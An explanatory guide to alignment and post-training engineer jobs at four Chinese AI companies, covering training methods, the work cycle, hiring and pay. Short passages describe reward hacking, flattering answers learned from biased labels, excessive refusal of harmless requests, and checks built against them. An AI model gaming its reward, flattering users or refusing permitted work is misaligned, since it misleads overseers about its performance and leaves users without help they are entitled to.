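# Alignment algorithm engineer jobs at Chinese language model companies

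## What an alignment algorithm engineer is

An alignment algorithm engineer (对齐算法工程师) trains a large language model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi, produce text one word or piece of a word at a time. Most of the job falls under post-training (后训练), all the training done after a model has learned to predict text. ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) hire for this kind of work, though mostly under other titles.

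对齐 means to line things up, and it is the standard Chinese translation of "alignment". 算法工程师, literally "algorithm engineer", is the usual Chinese title for a machine learning engineer and doesn't imply that the holder invents algorithms. The word before it normally names a field. The Shenzhen Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *深圳市人工智能产业高端紧缺岗位清单* (2024), a draft list of scarce AI jobs, includes a "large model algorithm expert" (大模型算法专家) and a "multimodal perception algorithm expert". 对齐 is slightly odd in this position because it names a stage of training instead of a type of model. Companies that follow the usual pattern call the same person a large model algorithm engineer, so the title doesn't mention alignment.

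An applicant can learn very little about the work from that broader title. RealAI (2025), an AI security company with roots at Tsinghua University, advertised for a 大模型算法工程师 with four duties, none of which involved training a model to give better answers: platform integration, data storage, optimizing applications and helping to win business.

### From predicting text to giving good answers

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. PaddleNLP's *大模型新手指南*, a beginners' guide to an open-source language model toolkit, points out that this goal is not directly connected to the quality of the model's answers. An alignment engineer starts with a pre-trained model, which may invent facts or produce abusive text.

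The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training the model to imitate example answers. It is also called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with good responses. In the sample from PaddleNLP's guide, the input is a string of attributes (a skirt, blue, fresh style, butterfly bow) and the target is a sentence of advertising copy. After training on enough of these, the model can write copy for a skirt that wasn't in the examples. But imitation does little to teach it which of two passable answers is better.

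Preference training is meant to supply that. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. In PaddleNLP's sample pair, the preferred answer politely asks for more context, and the other rambles about ghost operatives and Second World War spies. Neither does what the prompt asked. A preferred answer can still be bad, because the label records only which of the two is better.

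Engineers can use such pairs in two main ways:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a second model that learns from the pairs to score answers. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model towards higher scores. Reinforcement learning is the general name for training by trial and score. A variant called RLAIF takes its feedback from an AI system instead of from people.
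- Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains on the pairs themselves, making the preferred answer more probable and the other one less so.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model trained against it for long enough tends to learn to earn high scores in ways the designers did not intend, for example by writing long, flattering answers. This is called reward hacking. One defence is a verifiable reward, a score from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. An April 2025 paper by Wei Shen and colleagues, listed on ByteDance Seed's *LLM* page, compared several kinds of scorer. Automatic verifiers held up best against reward hacking, followed by reward models that had a correct answer to compare against, and then by those that had only the fine-tuned model's own best attempts. Qualities such as tact have no automatic test,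 so preference data remains necessary for much of what a chatbot does.

### Three meanings of 对齐

The definition of alignment doesn't help in working out what a job involves, because nearly the same definition can introduce very different subjects. PaddleNLP's guide defines alignment as making a model's behaviour consistent with human expectations or values, then discusses preference pairs. A Peking University survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, gives nearly the same definition, but with "intentions" instead of "expectations". Within a few lines it cites a 2023 statement by AI experts and public figures that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

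The English term "alignment" is ambiguous too. Zhong, a language researcher who moved into the field in 2021, notes in *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer* that some people take it to mean preventing AI systems from taking over the world, while others take it to mean "optimizing for human ratings". In Chinese job advertisements, it helps to separate three meanings.

**Product alignment** is making a model more useful, pleasant and reliable for a product's users. This is what "alignment" usually means in the job title "alignment algorithm engineer." ByteDance's *Research Scientist in Large Language Model (LLM)*, an advertisement for a post in San Jose, lists "preference alignment" with data construction, instruction tuning and model optimization. Baidu's *2027 AIDU Large Language Model Algorithm Engineer* includes "alignment optimization" in a list that runs from pre-training to inference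 (running the finished model). Neither phrase suggests a concern with dangerous AI.

**Content compliance** means making a model's outputs meet legal rules on prohibited content. It overlaps with moderation work that internet platforms did long before chatbots. RealAI's advertisement lists content moderation (内容审核) among the duties of a computer vision algorithm engineer, along with data security and audio and video generation. That job is different from alignment algorithm engineer, so the advertisement shows only that an algorithm engineer can be assigned moderation work. Companies also give related work to people outside engineering. The background ByteDance prefers for its *Model Safety Analyst* role includes risk management and "Trust & Safety", the industry's name for dealing with harmful content and abuse on a platform.

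**Safety alignment** aims to keep capable models from deceiving people, acting without authorization or causing severe harm. ByteDance advertises jobs in this area on its Alignment & Preparedness team, whose duties include reducing deception and unauthorized actions by AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks.

All three kinds of alignment can use SFT, preference pairs and reinforcement learning, so the methods don't distinguish them. The same training run can teach a model to refuse both to explain how to build a weapon and to discuss a banned topic. Some advertisements also mix the meanings. Hays' *AI 后训练*, a recruiter's listing for an unnamed technology company in Shanghai, requires instruction data, preference data and "safety-related data", then tests of quality, safety and user experience. A candidate would have to ask what the company means by safety. The most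 revealing question is probably which failures the team gets blamed for: unhappy users, prohibited outputs, or a model that does something dangerous while appearing to behave well.

"Alignment" also has an unrelated technical use. When ByteDance praises the "image-text alignment" of its picture generator, it means that the pictures match their descriptions.

### One team description under two names

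ByteDance launched its Top Seed programme for young researchers in May 2024, according to 心月 (2025) of the news site Huanqiu. At least two versions of the programme's web page, *Top Seed Talent Program*, exist. One lists instruction tuning, reward models, RLHF, RLAIF and "self-learning models" as the work of "The Alignment team". The other has the same list in the same words under "The Post-Training team", so for an applicant the two names describe the same job. Neither version is dated, so they don't establish which name came first or when ByteDance changed it.

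The Post-Training version also introduces a mentor who works on "super alignment", which elsewhere usually means controlling AI systems more capable than people. ByteDance doesn't define the term, and the achievement it credits to the mentor is a widely used set of test questions for language models.

ByteDance has since merged Top Seed into a general campus programme, whose launch 心月 (2026) reported on April 1, 2026. None of the research directions in ByteDance Seed's *Foundation Model Campus Recruitment* contains the word "alignment", but they still cover product alignment under plainer names, such as "Model personality settings and linguistic styles" and "Apply user feedback signals". ByteDance Seed's careers page uses the word in a separate call for ten researchers to join Alignment & Preparedness. Someone who searches the company's vacancies for "alignment", hoping to improve a chatbot's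 answers, may well find the safety team's call instead.

### The four employers and their job titles

**ByteDance**, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, set up its Seed team in 2023 to build the models behind Doubao and other products. On the team's language model page, the closest title to "alignment algorithm engineer" is 大语言模型算法工程师-Seed, "large language model algorithm engineer". The page also lists a "research expert" title and an internship. Its description of post-training first mentions raising the model's intelligence, then has half a line on aligning with human preferences (对齐人类偏好). The newest paper on the page dates from August 2025, so some of the titles may have changed. ByteDance has also advertised a *Research Scientist* post on a separate team, "Seed Responsible AI", which covers the reliability and safety of models.

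**Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models. Its staff who do this work tend to be listed simply as "Algorithm Engineer". Huang, an Algorithm Engineer on the consumer-facing Qwen App, works on SFT, RLHF, data retrieval and making models cheaper to run. LLM People's *Alibaba Qwen*, a third-party directory, gives the same title to Le Yu, who works on "post-training alignment" in the Qwen team itself. Another title is "Research and Development Engineer", which AMD's profile *Ju Huang* gives to an Alibaba employee whose team builds reinforcement learning systems for "human preference alignment" and reasoning.

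Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, left around the start of March 2026. Caixin Global's *In Profile the Alibaba Engineer Behind Qwen Who Walked Away* (2026) links his exit partly to a disagreement over structure, in which Lin wanted to keep pre-training and post-training integrated while the market was moving towards separating them. Alibaba then recruited Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind to replace Yu Bowen as head of post-training research, according to unnamed sources in KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen*. But LLM People lists Nan Duan as head of post-training. That entry is undated and the two roles may differ, so candidates may want to ask who runs the team now.

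**Moonshot AI** is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, then the largest open-source language model by parameter count, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot seems to call this work "RL", for reinforcement learning. Chen, a 2025 intern who researches reinforcement learning in post-training, describes himself as part of the company's "RL team", as does Mo Li, a Tsinghua doctoral student, on the academic site OpenReview. Two interns are weak evidence of how Moonshot titles its permanent jobs.

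**Zhipu** makes the GLM family of models and sells mainly to businesses. Wei, recruiting for the company around the time of GLM-4, advertised for a "large model algorithm scientist/engineer" (大模型算法科学家/工程师). Wei listed the vacancies largely by model, with separate entries for GLM-4, for a model that handles images and for one that writes code. The advertisement is several model generations old, and Zhipu may have reorganized since.

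None of these titles contains 对齐, so "alignment algorithm engineer" is best treated as a description of the work. Useful search terms are 后训练, RLHF, 奖励模型 (reward model) and 大模型算法工程师. Reading the duties closely then helps identify which results are alignment jobs.

### How far to trust the evidence

The evidence is best for ByteDance. Alibaba's, Moonshot's and Zhipu's own job pages did not open, so their titles above come from profiles, a directory and an old recruiting notice. Alibaba's model laboratory has its own careers site, linked from the *Alibaba_Tongyi_Lab* profile on Hugging Face. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers postings from all four companies but gives no separate findings on alignment roles.

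A job advertisement is good evidence of what a company wants applicants to think it needs, but weaker evidence of how an engineer spends the week. The Top Seed pages show that a description can easily stay in use after a team's name has changed. The pay and benefits in ByteDance's American advertisements follow American terms and don't carry over to a job in Beijing. Reposts on job boards may stay up after the vacancy has closed.

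Employees' own pages are more specific about tasks, but people write them partly to impress their next employer. Press reports are the best source on departures and internal disputes, though they often rely on anonymous insiders who favor one side. Recruiters see real offers, but they earn money by filling posts. Their figures usually refer to the annual package (年包), which is a year's salary, bonus and the stated value of shares or options. The shares or options can be worth much less than stated, especially if the company isn't publicly traded.

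First-hand complaints and interview stories would normally come from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site; Nowcoder (牛客), where candidates compare interviews; and Maimai (脉脉), a professional network known for anonymous workplace gossip. A search for Zhihu threads on this job found none, and Nowcoder and Maimai were not searched separately, so no claim here is based on a forum post.

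## What the work involves, from preference data to a released model

Post-training teams improve a model in cycles. They find answers that users dislike, write rules for what makes an answer better, collect preference pairs, train the model, evaluate it, test it with some users, and start again on whatever is still wrong. As an example of one cycle, suppose people ask a chatbot for a two-sentence apology to a colleague and it keeps writing five paragraphs.

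### Finding bad answers and writing the rules

The team learns of failures like this from complaints, thumbs-down clicks and samples of logged conversations. The engineer decides which are common enough to matter and whether training is the right fix. Changing the product's standing instructions to the model takes much less work than training, so it's usually worth trying first.

Usage data can change much of what a team works on. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), which covers the models behind its current products, analyzes what programmers ask them to do. Requests about the look and layout of web pages far outnumbered those about server software, and fixing bugs was the most common task. ByteDance concluded that its models should prioritize web languages, page layout and tracing errors. The card also reports "considerable gaps" with Anthropic's Claude in coding, which gives the team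 another area to improve.

The engineer then writes labeling rules. "Prefer the shorter answer" would be a bad rule for the apology, because a one-line reply that never says sorry would win. A better rule might rank following the request first, then accuracy, then tone, and count length only when the user has set a limit. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes these rules as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The buyer and the labeling company agree on them before annotators start.

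Annotators usually use a short scale to mark how strongly they prefer one answer over another. They can mark a tie only if the scale has an odd number of points. Training often uses only which answer they preferred, not how strongly. The engineer also has to decide whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the replies, because people may favor answers that agree with them, and the model can then learn to flatter.

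### Buying and cleaning preference pairs

Some companies employ their own annotators, and many buy labels from specialist vendors. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and vendor use the early batches to settle the rules, and the buyer expects to discard more of that data. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. The engineer needs working training and evaluation code before the first delivery because there is little time to correct the annotators once labeling starts. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert's example vendor is Scale AI, an American company, so prices and terms in China may well differ.

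The answers in the preference pairs should come from the model in training or a closely related one. Otherwise annotators spend their time correcting mistakes that the model doesn't make. Pairs from an old model therefore lose much of their value, and infrastructure engineers have to keep a recent version running for the annotators.

The alignment engineer does most of the cleaning, which includes reading samples, giving the same pair to several annotators, removing duplicates and checking whether the preferred answers are systematically longer. Some pairs don't need annotators. The engineer can request the apology once with the two-sentence limit and once without it, then attach both answers to the prompt that contains the limit and mark the overlong one as rejected.

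Paid human work also requires more expertise than it used to. Lambert says that, apart from preferences, companies now mainly buy prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. Zhipu's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes maths and science problems that the company developed with outside annotation vendors, including some designed to require software tools. ByteDance hired subject experts to pick out the clear, verifiable questions from a difficult public exam for AI models. At MiniMax, another Chinese developer, web and mobile programmers write prompts and scoring criteria for app-building tasks, according to walkinglabs' *A Full View of Industrial Post-Training Practice*, a survey of company reports up to May 2026. An alignment engineer may therefore spend more time explaining tasks to physicists or programmers than comparing the tone of chatbot replies.

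### Choosing a training method

SFT may be enough if writers can supply good short apologies, but the team uses preference pairs when good answers are easier to recognize than to write.

**A reward model with reinforcement learning** suits a team that wants the model to practise on many new prompts, beyond those that annotators have seen. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and trains on this loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

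$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. Suppose the two-sentence apology scores 2.0 and the five-paragraph one scores 1.0. The gap is 1, the probability is about 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would correct them much more strongly. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because only the gap between scores matters.

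**DPO** suits a team with a fixed set of pairs and a limited budget, or one that wants a quick experiment. Its loss uses the model's own probabilities in place of separate scores:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

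Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y for prompt x, and π_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before training. The engineer sets β, which controls how closely the model stays to that copy. At the start the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. One drawback of DPO is that the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. Another is that the model never gets feedback on new mistakes it makes.

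**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that suits tasks where something can score many answers to the same prompt cheaply. That is often a verifiable reward, though a reward model can do it too. The model writes a group of G answers, and each answer's advantage measures how it did relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

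Suppose four programs written for the same prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 for passing or failing a test. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two working programs more probable and the broken ones less so. When all four pass or all four fail, comparing them gives no training signal. DAPO, a version of GRPO that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua published in 2025, discards such prompts and draws others.

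Choosing problems of the right difficulty is a large part of the job. For *GLM-5*, Zhipu kept maths and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could solve. It sampled answers to each problem in groups of 32. The alignment engineer chooses the problems, the rewards and when to stop training, while infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips busy. That is hard when one coding task takes far longer than the rest, so Zhipu generated answers on one set of chips and updated the model on another, so that neither step held up the other.

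### Evaluating and releasing the model

The engineer compares the new model with the old one on prompts held back from training, and usually has people rate answers from both without knowing which model wrote them. The new model's apologies should be shorter, but the team must also check whether it now writes only two sentences when someone asks for an essay.

Automatic evaluation also needs checking. Zhipu found that scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, depended on which AI model judged the answers and how it was prompted, so it kept both constant. For *GLM-5.3*, a later model, Zhipu removed the version history from some security tests and restricted web access so that the model couldn't look up solutions. It also replaced the standard anti-cheating checks in some tests, which had been rejecting legitimate work.

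If the results hold up, a product team gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. The engineer helps decide beforehand which results would stop the release. Time spent in the app is a tempting but risky measure, because people may keep talking to a model that flatters them. After release, the next round of work begins with new logs and complaints.

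### How the cycle goes wrong

The most common problem is noisy labels. Lambert reproduces a comparison ChatGPT once showed him, in which the two answers were so close in content that either choice could have been reasonable. When labels are noisy, annotators disagree with each other, and the reward model does little better than chance on pairs it hasn't seen. Engineers usually rewrite a vague labeling rule before buying more labels, because averaging out the confusion with more labels is expensive.

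A bias towards long answers is harder to spot because annotators share it. People tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted replies, and the reward model learns this preference. Average length then rises from round to round, but the new model does no better when answers of similar length are compared. According to walkinglabs, Moonshot countered this in Kimi k1.5, an early reasoning model, by giving extra reward to the shorter correct answers to the same problem. Rewarding brevity before the model can solve problems reliably may stop it from learning to work them out.

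In reward hacking, the reward typically keeps rising while human ratings stay flat or fall, so an engineer who watches only the reward curve will think the run is going well. In *GLM-5*, Zhipu defended against this by mixing three kinds of scorer. Fixed rules are precise but cover little, conventional reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit, and language models acting as judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, Kimi K3 got feedback from a visible checker while a hidden one tested it on other scenarios. The reward also depended on what the model had actually done to the system, not on what it reported finishing.

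Excessive refusal tends to result from preference data in which refusals are often the preferred response. A model trained on such data may decline to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. As the problem develops, the model refuses more harmless questions that contain alarming words. Its safety score can improve at the same time, because a model that refuses everything never gives a dangerous answer. The team therefore has to test harmless and harmful requests separately.

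Training can also change abilities unintentionally. Zhipu found that training for one goal after another eroded earlier skills. In the last stage of GLM-5's training, it repaired this through distillation, in which one model learns from another. The model wrote its own answers, and training moved its word-by-word probabilities towards those of saved versions from earlier stages. While Zhipu scaled up post-training for *GLM-5.3*, the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws "developed faster than we expected".

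### What the four companies' teams do now

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the standard post-training recipe in 2022 as SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2024 open recipes had added DPO, and in 2025 large-scale training on verifiable rewards became the main focus. Many 2026 recipes train separate specialists, for example in maths or coding, and merge them into one model, partly because different groups can then work on different specialists at the same time. A new hire is therefore likely to work on one domain and never see the whole of a model's training.

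**Zhipu** describes the process most clearly. It trained GLM-5 with SFT, then with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, and finally for general conversation. The agent stage used more than 10,000 software problems with automatic tests. The conversation stage is closest to the traditional alignment job, and its goals include correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality in tasks such as translation and role-play. Zhipu added answers by skilled human writers at this stage because models trained only on model-written text became wordy and formulaic.

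Zhipu's more recent work focuses more on agents. GLM-5.3 has the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2, so all its improvement came from post-training. Its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. According to SiliconANGLE, AI agents built the practice environments, and another agent checked that each exercise could be solved. Zhipu also automated some reward signals. According to a statement quoted by Constellation Research, the aim was to create tasks resembling "real units of expert work".

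**Moonshot** has moved the same way. According to Nain's summary in *Kimi K2* (2025), it trained Kimi K2 in 2025 by combining verifiable rewards with having the model critique answers against written criteria. For Kimi K3, a year later, it trained nine specialist models, covering general tasks, general agents and coding agents at three levels of effort, and distilled them into one. Neurohive reports that training and evaluation used more than 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. People still checked some of the example answers used for SFT.

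Less is publicly known about **Alibaba's** newest methods. It announced Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, but in November *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in post-training, still listed the technical report for the earlier Qwen3.5 as forthcoming. The most detailed information is from 2025. walkinglabs reports that Alibaba first trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, only on maths and code with automatic checks. It then used a general reward model for a small number of steps to improve instruction following and match human preferences. Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on reasoning first, using just 3,995 problems with automatic checkers. Later stages taught the model to give quick answers as well as long reasoning, and restored its general abilities.

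**ByteDance** published DAPO, a reinforcement learning method for training models to reason. Its Seed2.0 model card is most useful for learning what the company wants to improve. Readers can learn little from either about how ByteDance tunes Doubao for conversation.

Verifiable rewards and agent training have clearly displaced human preference tuning as the main part of these recipes, though preference tuning is still used for writing, conversation and role-play. Even there, models increasingly judge the responses, and people contribute more through rules, criteria and examples than by choosing between pairs of responses. Technical reports probably exaggerate the shift, because companies write them partly to explain good benchmark scores, which rarely reflect improvements in how a chatbot talks to users.

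### Two ByteDance advertisements and the working week

Job advertisements focus more on products than the technical reports do. ByteDance's advertisement for a *Large Language Model Application Algorithm Engineer* on the Doubao team lists making RLHF more efficient and helping its results carry over to new situations. The job also covers long step-by-step reasoning, post-training on images and speech, generating training data, emotional dialogue and creative writing. One engineer might therefore work on both of the trends in the technical reports and on the chatbot's emotional dialogue.

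The CapCut post, ByteDance's *Large Model Application Algorithm Engineer*, is narrower. The engineer aligns the video editor's model with users' preferences, using SFT and RLHF, and helps turn it into an expert video-making agent. Whether the cuts in a video feel right is a matter of taste, so this job probably involves more traditional preference work than a post on a coding model. Both advertisements have closed, and neither is dated.

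There is no good first-hand evidence on how engineers at these companies divide their week. They probably spend much of it on data, because most of the cycle involves choosing, writing, checking or interpreting data, and the training run is just one step. This will vary by team, so someone who builds coding environments may rarely work with annotators. Applicants could ask an interviewer how the team made the last model it released, including how long each step took and who wrote the labeling rules.

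## What employers ask for and what they pay

The four companies hire post-training staff through campus recruitment, elite graduate programs, internships and recruiters. ByteDance is again the best documented and Moonshot the least.

### Campus recruitment and elite programs

ByteDance's current campus program is open to bachelor's, master's and PhD students graduating between September 2026 and August 2027. ByteDance Seed asks for deep expertise, "proven work" in some area of foundation models and strong practical skills, but doesn't require a paper. For the previous graduating class, Top Seed, the elite program it absorbed, limited full-time places to PhDs and expected influential papers or significant open-source work. ByteDance sent applicants interested in AI safety to a separate program, Soaring Star.

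The looser rules may affect who applies more than who is accepted. 孙欣 (2026) reports in *大厂疯抢AI人* that one of Top Seed's main recruiting methods was to go through research papers and phone their authors one by one. One intern whom ByteDance presents as a success led development of HybridFlow, an open-source system for reinforcement learning on language models. Few applicants can match that, but public code for a small post-training project would at least show relevant experience.

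The 2027 intake of Alibaba's elite program, 阿里星 ("Ali Star"), covers foundation models, AI infrastructure, language model applications, industrial AI and computing architecture, according to *AI人才争夺战，科技大厂招人看重啥？* (中新经纬, 2026). Post-training could fall under foundation models or language model applications. The article gives no degree or publication requirement. Alibaba's ordinary campus recruitment has new titles such as "AI application algorithm engineer", which are worth adding to a job search.

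In the old recruiting notice for Zhipu, Wei asked for a master's or PhD in computer science, AI or a related field and a solid research record, and listed RLHF among the research areas. Zhipu also recruits through its ties to Tsinghua University. Some students join the company hoping to do a graduate degree under its chief scientist, Tang Jie, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a reprint of a September 2026 report by the technology outlet 36Kr.

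The only evidence about Moonshot's recruitment is indirect. Lin Fan, chief executive of the professional network Maimai, told 孙欣 that the biggest companies still prefer PhDs from China's nine most elite universities, while smaller but technically strong firms recruit mainly from a longer list of leading universities. Maimai places Moonshot in the second group, but that group also includes chip and robotics companies, so this is weak evidence about hiring for Moonshot's model team.

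### Internships and experienced hiring

Interns can do central post-training work. ByteDance Seed describes one who used reinforcement learning to combine several specialist abilities in a single model during the development of Seed1.8 and Seed2.0. Yang Ling, an assistant professor at Peking University, says in Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China's Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* that many of the university's postgraduates have interned at ByteDance and that interns may work directly on model training.

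An internship can also lead to a job. One graduate student told 36Kr that his manager had mentioned pay of about 3 million yuan a year if he became a permanent employee. 36Kr doesn't name the company or say how many interns get permanent jobs, but applicants can ask a team how many of its interns got offers last year.

For experienced hires, the most specific advertisement is the Shanghai post-training job listed by Hays. The employer wants:

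- a bachelor's or master's degree;
- at least two years in machine learning, language processing or model training;
- practical experience of fine-tuning, supervised learning or reinforcement learning;
- good Python and some familiarity with training across many chips.

The employer doesn't ask for research papers. The summary line above the advertisement says that any degree and any amount of experience will do, which contradicts the requirements below it, so someone with 18 months' experience may as well apply.

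The best-known teams are harder to join. Companies that once made offers to mid-tier candidates now want people who went straight from a top university to a leading lab and completed whole projects there, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Recruiters told 36Kr that they search conference papers, GitHub contributor lists and technical posts on X because suitable candidates rarely post CVs on job sites.

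### How much experience the postings require

Wu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI collected 1,604 job postings from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and compared the technical jobs with those at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. For each job they recorded the minimum years of experience, using the lower end of any range and counting campus jobs as zero. On June 23, 2026, the average minimum was 1.6 years at the Chinese companies and 5.5 at the American ones.

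The mean among postings that stated a number of years is more relevant to anyone applying outside campus recruitment. It was 3.4 for Chinese postings and still 5.5 for American ones. If both Chinese means are right, roughly half the jobs behind the 1.6 figure counted as zero. It isn't clear which jobs those were, because one note in the study says that postings with no stated requirement counted as zero, while the note under the chart says they were excluded unless they were campus jobs.

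Campus postings made up nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles. Of the postings that gave a location, 93% listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63% listed Beijing.

The recruitment site 51job found much stricter requirements, with 60% of AI vacancies requiring five to ten years' experience in a particular industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Artificial Intelligence Job Boom with Rising Salaries and Strict Experience Requirements* (2026). But 51job counted vacancies in 22 sectors, and a manufacturer hiring an AI specialist probably cares more about knowledge of the business than a chatbot company does.

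### Interviews

ByteDance Seed usually holds three to five technical interviews and one with human resources. A candidate can have only one ByteDance application in progress at a time, so someone who already has an internship offer from another team needs to contact the recruiter first.

The best first-hand account comes from a Tsinghua master's graduate who spoke to 中新经纬 under the pseudonym Yu Bai. Yu began applying in August 2025, having completed several language model internships, including at AMD and Tencent. After several rounds of interviews, ByteDance, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent offered Yu algorithm jobs, but Yu chose the delivery company Meituan. Interviewers at Gaode, Alibaba's map service, asked how to recommend tourist routes automatically. Yu proposed combining AI with route planning and using retrieval to turn opinions about places into measurable quantities. Yu had the impression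 that interviewers cared less about writing code, which AI tools now do quickly, than about turning a business problem into a technical one.

Yu's interviews covered language model jobs generally. *Must‑Know Large‑Model Interview Questions for RLHF Candidates*, from Baobao Algorithm Notes, covers RLHF jobs. It is a condensed repost of 23 questions from an engineer who moved into the field from game AI. Several are practical, such as what to do about an inaccurate reward model. Others test candidates on the details of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that is common in RLHF.

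One question is about λ, a PPO setting that controls how far ahead the algorithm looks when it compares predicted reward with actual reward. The predictions normally come from a second network, trained to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Setting λ to 1 counts all the reward that follows, which is right on average but noisy, while setting it to 0 uses only one step, which is steadier but carries over the second network's mistakes. The list is undated but probably several years old, since it names ChatGLM and Baichuan among the typical Chinese base models. A candidate today would probably also need to explain why GRPO doesn't need the second network.

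### Pay on the main model teams

36Kr gives the fullest account of pay by level. The figures are annual packages, and the yearly equivalent for interns assumes 250 working days.

| Group | Pay in yuan | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Most sought-after researchers and leaders | Over 100 million a year | A few on each company's model team |
| Well-known specialists | Over 10 million a year | About 10 to 20 at each large company |
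| Top graduates, including Top Seed and 阿里星 | 5 million or more a year | A few dozen at each company |
| Front-line algorithm staff | 2–3 million a year | The largest group |
| PhD interns in core areas at ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | 5,000–6,000 a day, or about 1.25–1.5 million a year | Not stated |

These figures come from recruiters and employees, most of them anonymous, and people are more likely to tell a reporter about an impressive offer than an ordinary one. Yu's account provides some support, since several companies offered Yu packages of just over 1 million yuan in the 2025 recruiting season. An algorithm engineer told 36Kr that an ordinary researcher would have accepted about that much in 2025 but now expects at least 2 million.

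Much of a pay package may not be cash. A PhD graduate who joined ByteDance this year said a 6 million yuan package consisted of cash, a bonus, ByteDance options and "Doubao shares" (豆包股), which the company gives only to staff in AI-related businesses. ByteDance has set a price for Doubao shares and offers to buy them back, which makes them easier to value than most private shares. Zhipu is listed, so its shares have a market price, which can fall. It helps candidates to ask how much of the package is cash, when they will own the shares, and whether they can sell them.

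### Advertised salaries and survey averages

Recruitment platforms and advertisements give much lower figures, usually by the month. Chinese employers often pay more than 12 months' salary a year, with the extra months as a bonus. August 2026 listings on Liepin's *Applied AI Engineer(with homebase option)* page mostly offered 14 to 16 months. The table below therefore converts each monthly figure to annual pay, using 12 and 15 months.

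The Maimai averages for researchers and team heads come from 孙欣 and cover January to April 2026. 紫牛新闻's *月薪最高20万，脉脉上线AI人才节* (2026) gives Maimai's average for all new AI jobs from January to July and the ByteDance salary. *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan* (Du, 2026) gives 51job's figures on language model engineers and data trainers. The median for all AI jobs is from 51job's July report.

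| Job and type of figure | Yuan a month | Yearly, 12 months | Yearly, 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data trainers, 51job median | 8,977 | 108,000 | 135,000 |
| All AI jobs, 51job median | 25,340 | 304,000 | 380,000 |
| Language model algorithm engineers, 51job median | 27,329 | 328,000 | 410,000 |
| Post-training engineer in Shanghai, advertisement | 30,000–55,000 | 360,000–660,000 | 450,000–825,000 |
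| ByteDance AI search algorithm engineer, advertisement | 50,000–80,000 | 600,000–960,000 | 750,000–1.2 million |
| All new AI jobs, Maimai average | 63,160 | 758,000 | 947,000 |
| Algorithm researchers, Maimai average | 74,441 | 893,000 | 1.12 million |
| AI scientists and team heads, Maimai average | 132,796 | 1.59 million | 1.99 million |

At the exchange rate in Du's article, 1 million yuan is about $149,000.

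The gap between 410,000 yuan and 2 million yuan exists mostly because the sources count different people. 51job surveyed 6,352 companies of many kinds for its campus report. Du calls the language model figure a starting salary in one place and part of "expected salary" in another. Maimai says it has many mid-level and senior users, and its figures are averages, which a few very high salaries can raise. 36Kr reports on the core model teams of the richest employers.

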